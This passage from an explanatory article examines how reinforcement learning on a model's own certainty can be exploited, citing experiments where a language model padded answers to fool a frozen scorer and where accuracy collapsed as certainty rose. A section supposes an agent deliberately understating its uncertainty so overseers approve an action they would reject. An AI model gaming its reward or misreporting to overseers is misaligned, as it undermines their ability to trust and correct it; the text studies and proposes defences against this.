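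The model wrote seven answers to each mathematics problem, and training made those with above-average self-certainty more likely. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 63.6% when it was trained on the correct answers instead. Certainty was therefore a useful indicator of correctness, at least at the start.

Zhao and colleagues also tried raising self-certainty directly by passing its gradient into the model. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. This experiment is the closest observed case to the leak in the running example, because training could raise the certainty without improving the answers. In Intuitor, self-certainty affects only how strongly training favours each finished answer, and no gradient passes through it.

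Blocking the gradient didn't stop the model from exploiting a fixed scorer. When a frozen copy of the original model scored certainty, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to append an already solved second problem to its answers. The extra text received a high certainty score, so answers became much longer while accuracy collapsed. The researchers avoided this by having the current model score its own answers, and reported stable training.

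That stability did not hold in later runs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, used Intuitor's reward to train a different small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero as its certainty rose. At the end of training with Intuitor's reward, one model was asked to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off the list, checked the list repeatedly and gave a wrong final answer. Its self-certainty was higher than in its earlier, correct answer to the same problem.

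Lu and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which the same rise and fall must occur. The system chooses among a common wrong answer, the right answer and a rare wrong answer, which have certainty rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(θ × reward), where θ grows as training continues, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

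| Answer | θ = 0 | θ = 2.19 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 80% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Right answer | 19% | 52% | 11% |
| Rare wrong answer | 1% | 24% | 88% |

Rewarding certainty at first makes the right answer more frequent, because it is more certain than the common mistake. Eventually the rare mistake, which is the most certain, replaces the right answer. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to keep optimising the reward.

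One remedy is to make the reward harder to earn. The method sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and computes the average certainty in ten windows spread across the ranking. One answer beats another only if it is more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns the reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem. Training excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every eligible answer has the same reward.

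In one comparison, this version peaked at 73.4% accuracy and ended at 72.7%, while Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. Simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent the collapse on the Qwen model. Randomly discarding 40% of the answers led to a final accuracy of 15%, and rewarding only the two most certain answers in each group led to 6%. But this version's reward still comes entirely from the model's own certainty, and Lu and colleagues give no guarantee that training will remain stable. They tested models of up to about 3 billion parameters for at most 115 training steps. The Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, although its average over twelve tests rose from 39.2% to 45.3%.

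*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supplements the certainty reward with training on a small set of verified worked answers. Where a verified answer exists, the method measures whether each step of the model's reasoning makes its final answer more probable. If the steps add little, training relies mostly on the verified answer. With limited supervision, a small model averaged 54% across four tests, compared with 49% for Intuitor and 48% for the worked answers alone. Four experts found that badly supported reasoning was concentrated where the measure was low, so the measure can help identify some unearned confidence. However, a high value did not reliably indicate better support.

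### Rules that reward spread

Some agents add a bonus for spread instead of subtracting a penalty, usually so that they try unfamiliar actions. An upper confidence bound, for example, scores an action as its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5 in the running example, A scores 10.5, B 14 and C 21. Overstating an action's standard deviation now raises its score, and B would overtake C if the network reported B's standard deviation as more than 18.

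Penalties and bonuses for uncertainty also let different mistakes persist. Under a penalty, an agent avoids actions whose spread of outcomes it overestimates, so it may never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Under a bonus, the agent tries those actions and can learn from the results, but it may never try actions whose spread it underestimates.

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple choice to show that an inflated bonus can still waste many trials. One action gives a single random reward. The other leads through ten steps, each with a smaller random reward. The rewards are scaled so that the agent is equally uncertain about the two totals after trying each action the same number of times. But a common type of bonus adds up the standard deviations of the ten steps, which overstates the uncertainty about the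 second total by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The agent would have to try the second action ten times as often as the first for their bonuses to be equal.

In their simulation, the first action had the higher average reward, 1 against 0. An agent that added the variances soon found the better action, while the one that added standard deviations took much longer and lost more reward. The engineers' formula, rather than training, inflated the spread, but a network that learned to overstate its spread would have the same effect.

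Training can also reward a language model for varying its own behaviour. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewards correct answers and adds a small term based on the model's certainty. If the model fails a problem in more than 40% of its attempts, the term favours less certain answers. Otherwise, it favours more certain ones. Adding the term raised accuracy by 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points on two sets of competition problems.

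They motivate the rule with a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution and maximises

average reward + α × log(standard deviation)

A positive α did best when rewarding actions were hard to find, because it kept the policy searching widely, while a negative α did best when they were easy to find. But where the reward barely changes, a positive α lets the policy gain by widening its distribution even if it finds nothing useful. The language-model version limits this by keeping the reward for correct answers, which Intuitor lacks.

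### Would an agent misreport on purpose?

Ordinary training or a poorly chosen formula is enough to explain the distortion in all of these experiments. None of them shows an agent that has a better estimate of its uncertainty but reports a different one because of what the report will achieve, and such behavior remains a conjecture.

Whether an agent would have a reason to do so depends on its goal. Suppose its goal is to get the best penalised score according to its honest estimates. Falsely reporting a spread of 9 for C would then be a mistake by its own standard, because it would lead the agent to take an action it values at 9 instead of one it values at 10.

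The incentive changes if the agent's reward is the score computed from its report, because reporting a lower spread then increases the reward regardless of the action's outcome. It also changes if the agent is risk-neutral but its overseers apply the penalty. Such an agent prefers C, which the overseers would reject if the agent honestly reported its spread of 12. If it reports 9 instead, they approve C, and the agent gains an average of 3 units more than it would from B.

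Researchers could test for this by asking for the same estimate in two settings, one where the report affects which action the agent may take and one where it has no consequences. A consistent difference would suggest that the agent adapts its reports to how they will be used. It wouldn't show that the agent planned the difference, since training could have rewarded the same habit. An agent that recognised the test could also give matching reports in both settings.

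### Keeping the report separate from the score

The simplest defence is to block the gradient, so that policy training treats the reported spread as a fixed number. In the running example, this sets w to zero and removes the direct effect of policy training on the report. If the policy and the spread estimate share network layers, however, policy training changes those layers and can still shift the reports. Using a separate network for the spread, trained only on observed outcomes, removes this indirect effect too.

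A policy can still exploit errors already in a separate estimator, as happened with the frozen scorer. Updating the estimator on new data can correct these errors, but only if the data include real outcomes. When the language model scored its own answers, the scorer changed along with the policy but received no information about which answers were correct, and in Lu and colleagues' runs both went wrong together.

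### Checking reports against held-out outcomes

Another defence is to set aside some data, compare the reported spreads with the actual errors, and rescale the reports to match. If training had halved every report in the running example, C would score 12 and come first. Errors on the set-aside data would be twice as large as reported, and doubling the reports would restore the original scores. Checking whether the network is most certain where it is most accurate would miss this distortion, because halving every report doesn't change their order.

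A single scale factor can't correct a distortion that affects only some actions. Suppose the network reports an uncertainty of 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C. If nearly all the held-out cases involve A and B, the reported uncertainties look accurate overall, and the agent still chooses C, which scores 10.5.

Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to this kind of check. The split version sorts the prediction errors on held-out examples and uses one of the largest as a limit. With 99 held-out errors, a new error from the same source has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. This holds however badly the network estimates its own uncertainty, because it requires only that the new example be drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so errors on one kind of action can exceed the limit much more often than 10% of the time.

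*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning. It divides the disagreement among an ensemble's members by a conformal limit on the ensemble's errors on held-out data, then makes the agent more cautious where the result is high. On nine simulated running and hopping tasks, it averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 92.9 for the best method, which uses much more memory. In a single-run test on one hopping task, removing the calibration cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1.

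Upadhyay notes that the calibration applies one rescaling to the whole task and does not give a guarantee for each situation, and that its coverage holds when the limit is computed, not throughout training. The errors it uses also come partly from the ensemble's own estimates, because the method compares the value of one state with the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If every value estimate were too high by 100 and the discount factor were 0.99, each difference would change by only 1, so this kind of calibration can miss a large error shared by all the estimates.

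Held-out data are also less informative about the actions the agent selects. Suppose 30 actions all have C's mean and true spread, and the reported spreads have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The reports are right on average, so a check across all 30 finds no bias. But the agent picks the action with the lowest reported spread, which is about 8 on average, so at λ = 0.5 that action scores about 11 and beats B. This is the optimiser's curse applied to the spread instead of the mean. To detect this error, engineers have to check the outcomes of actions the agent chose, and repeat the check as the policy changes. They can't do this if the agent is limited to fixed records.
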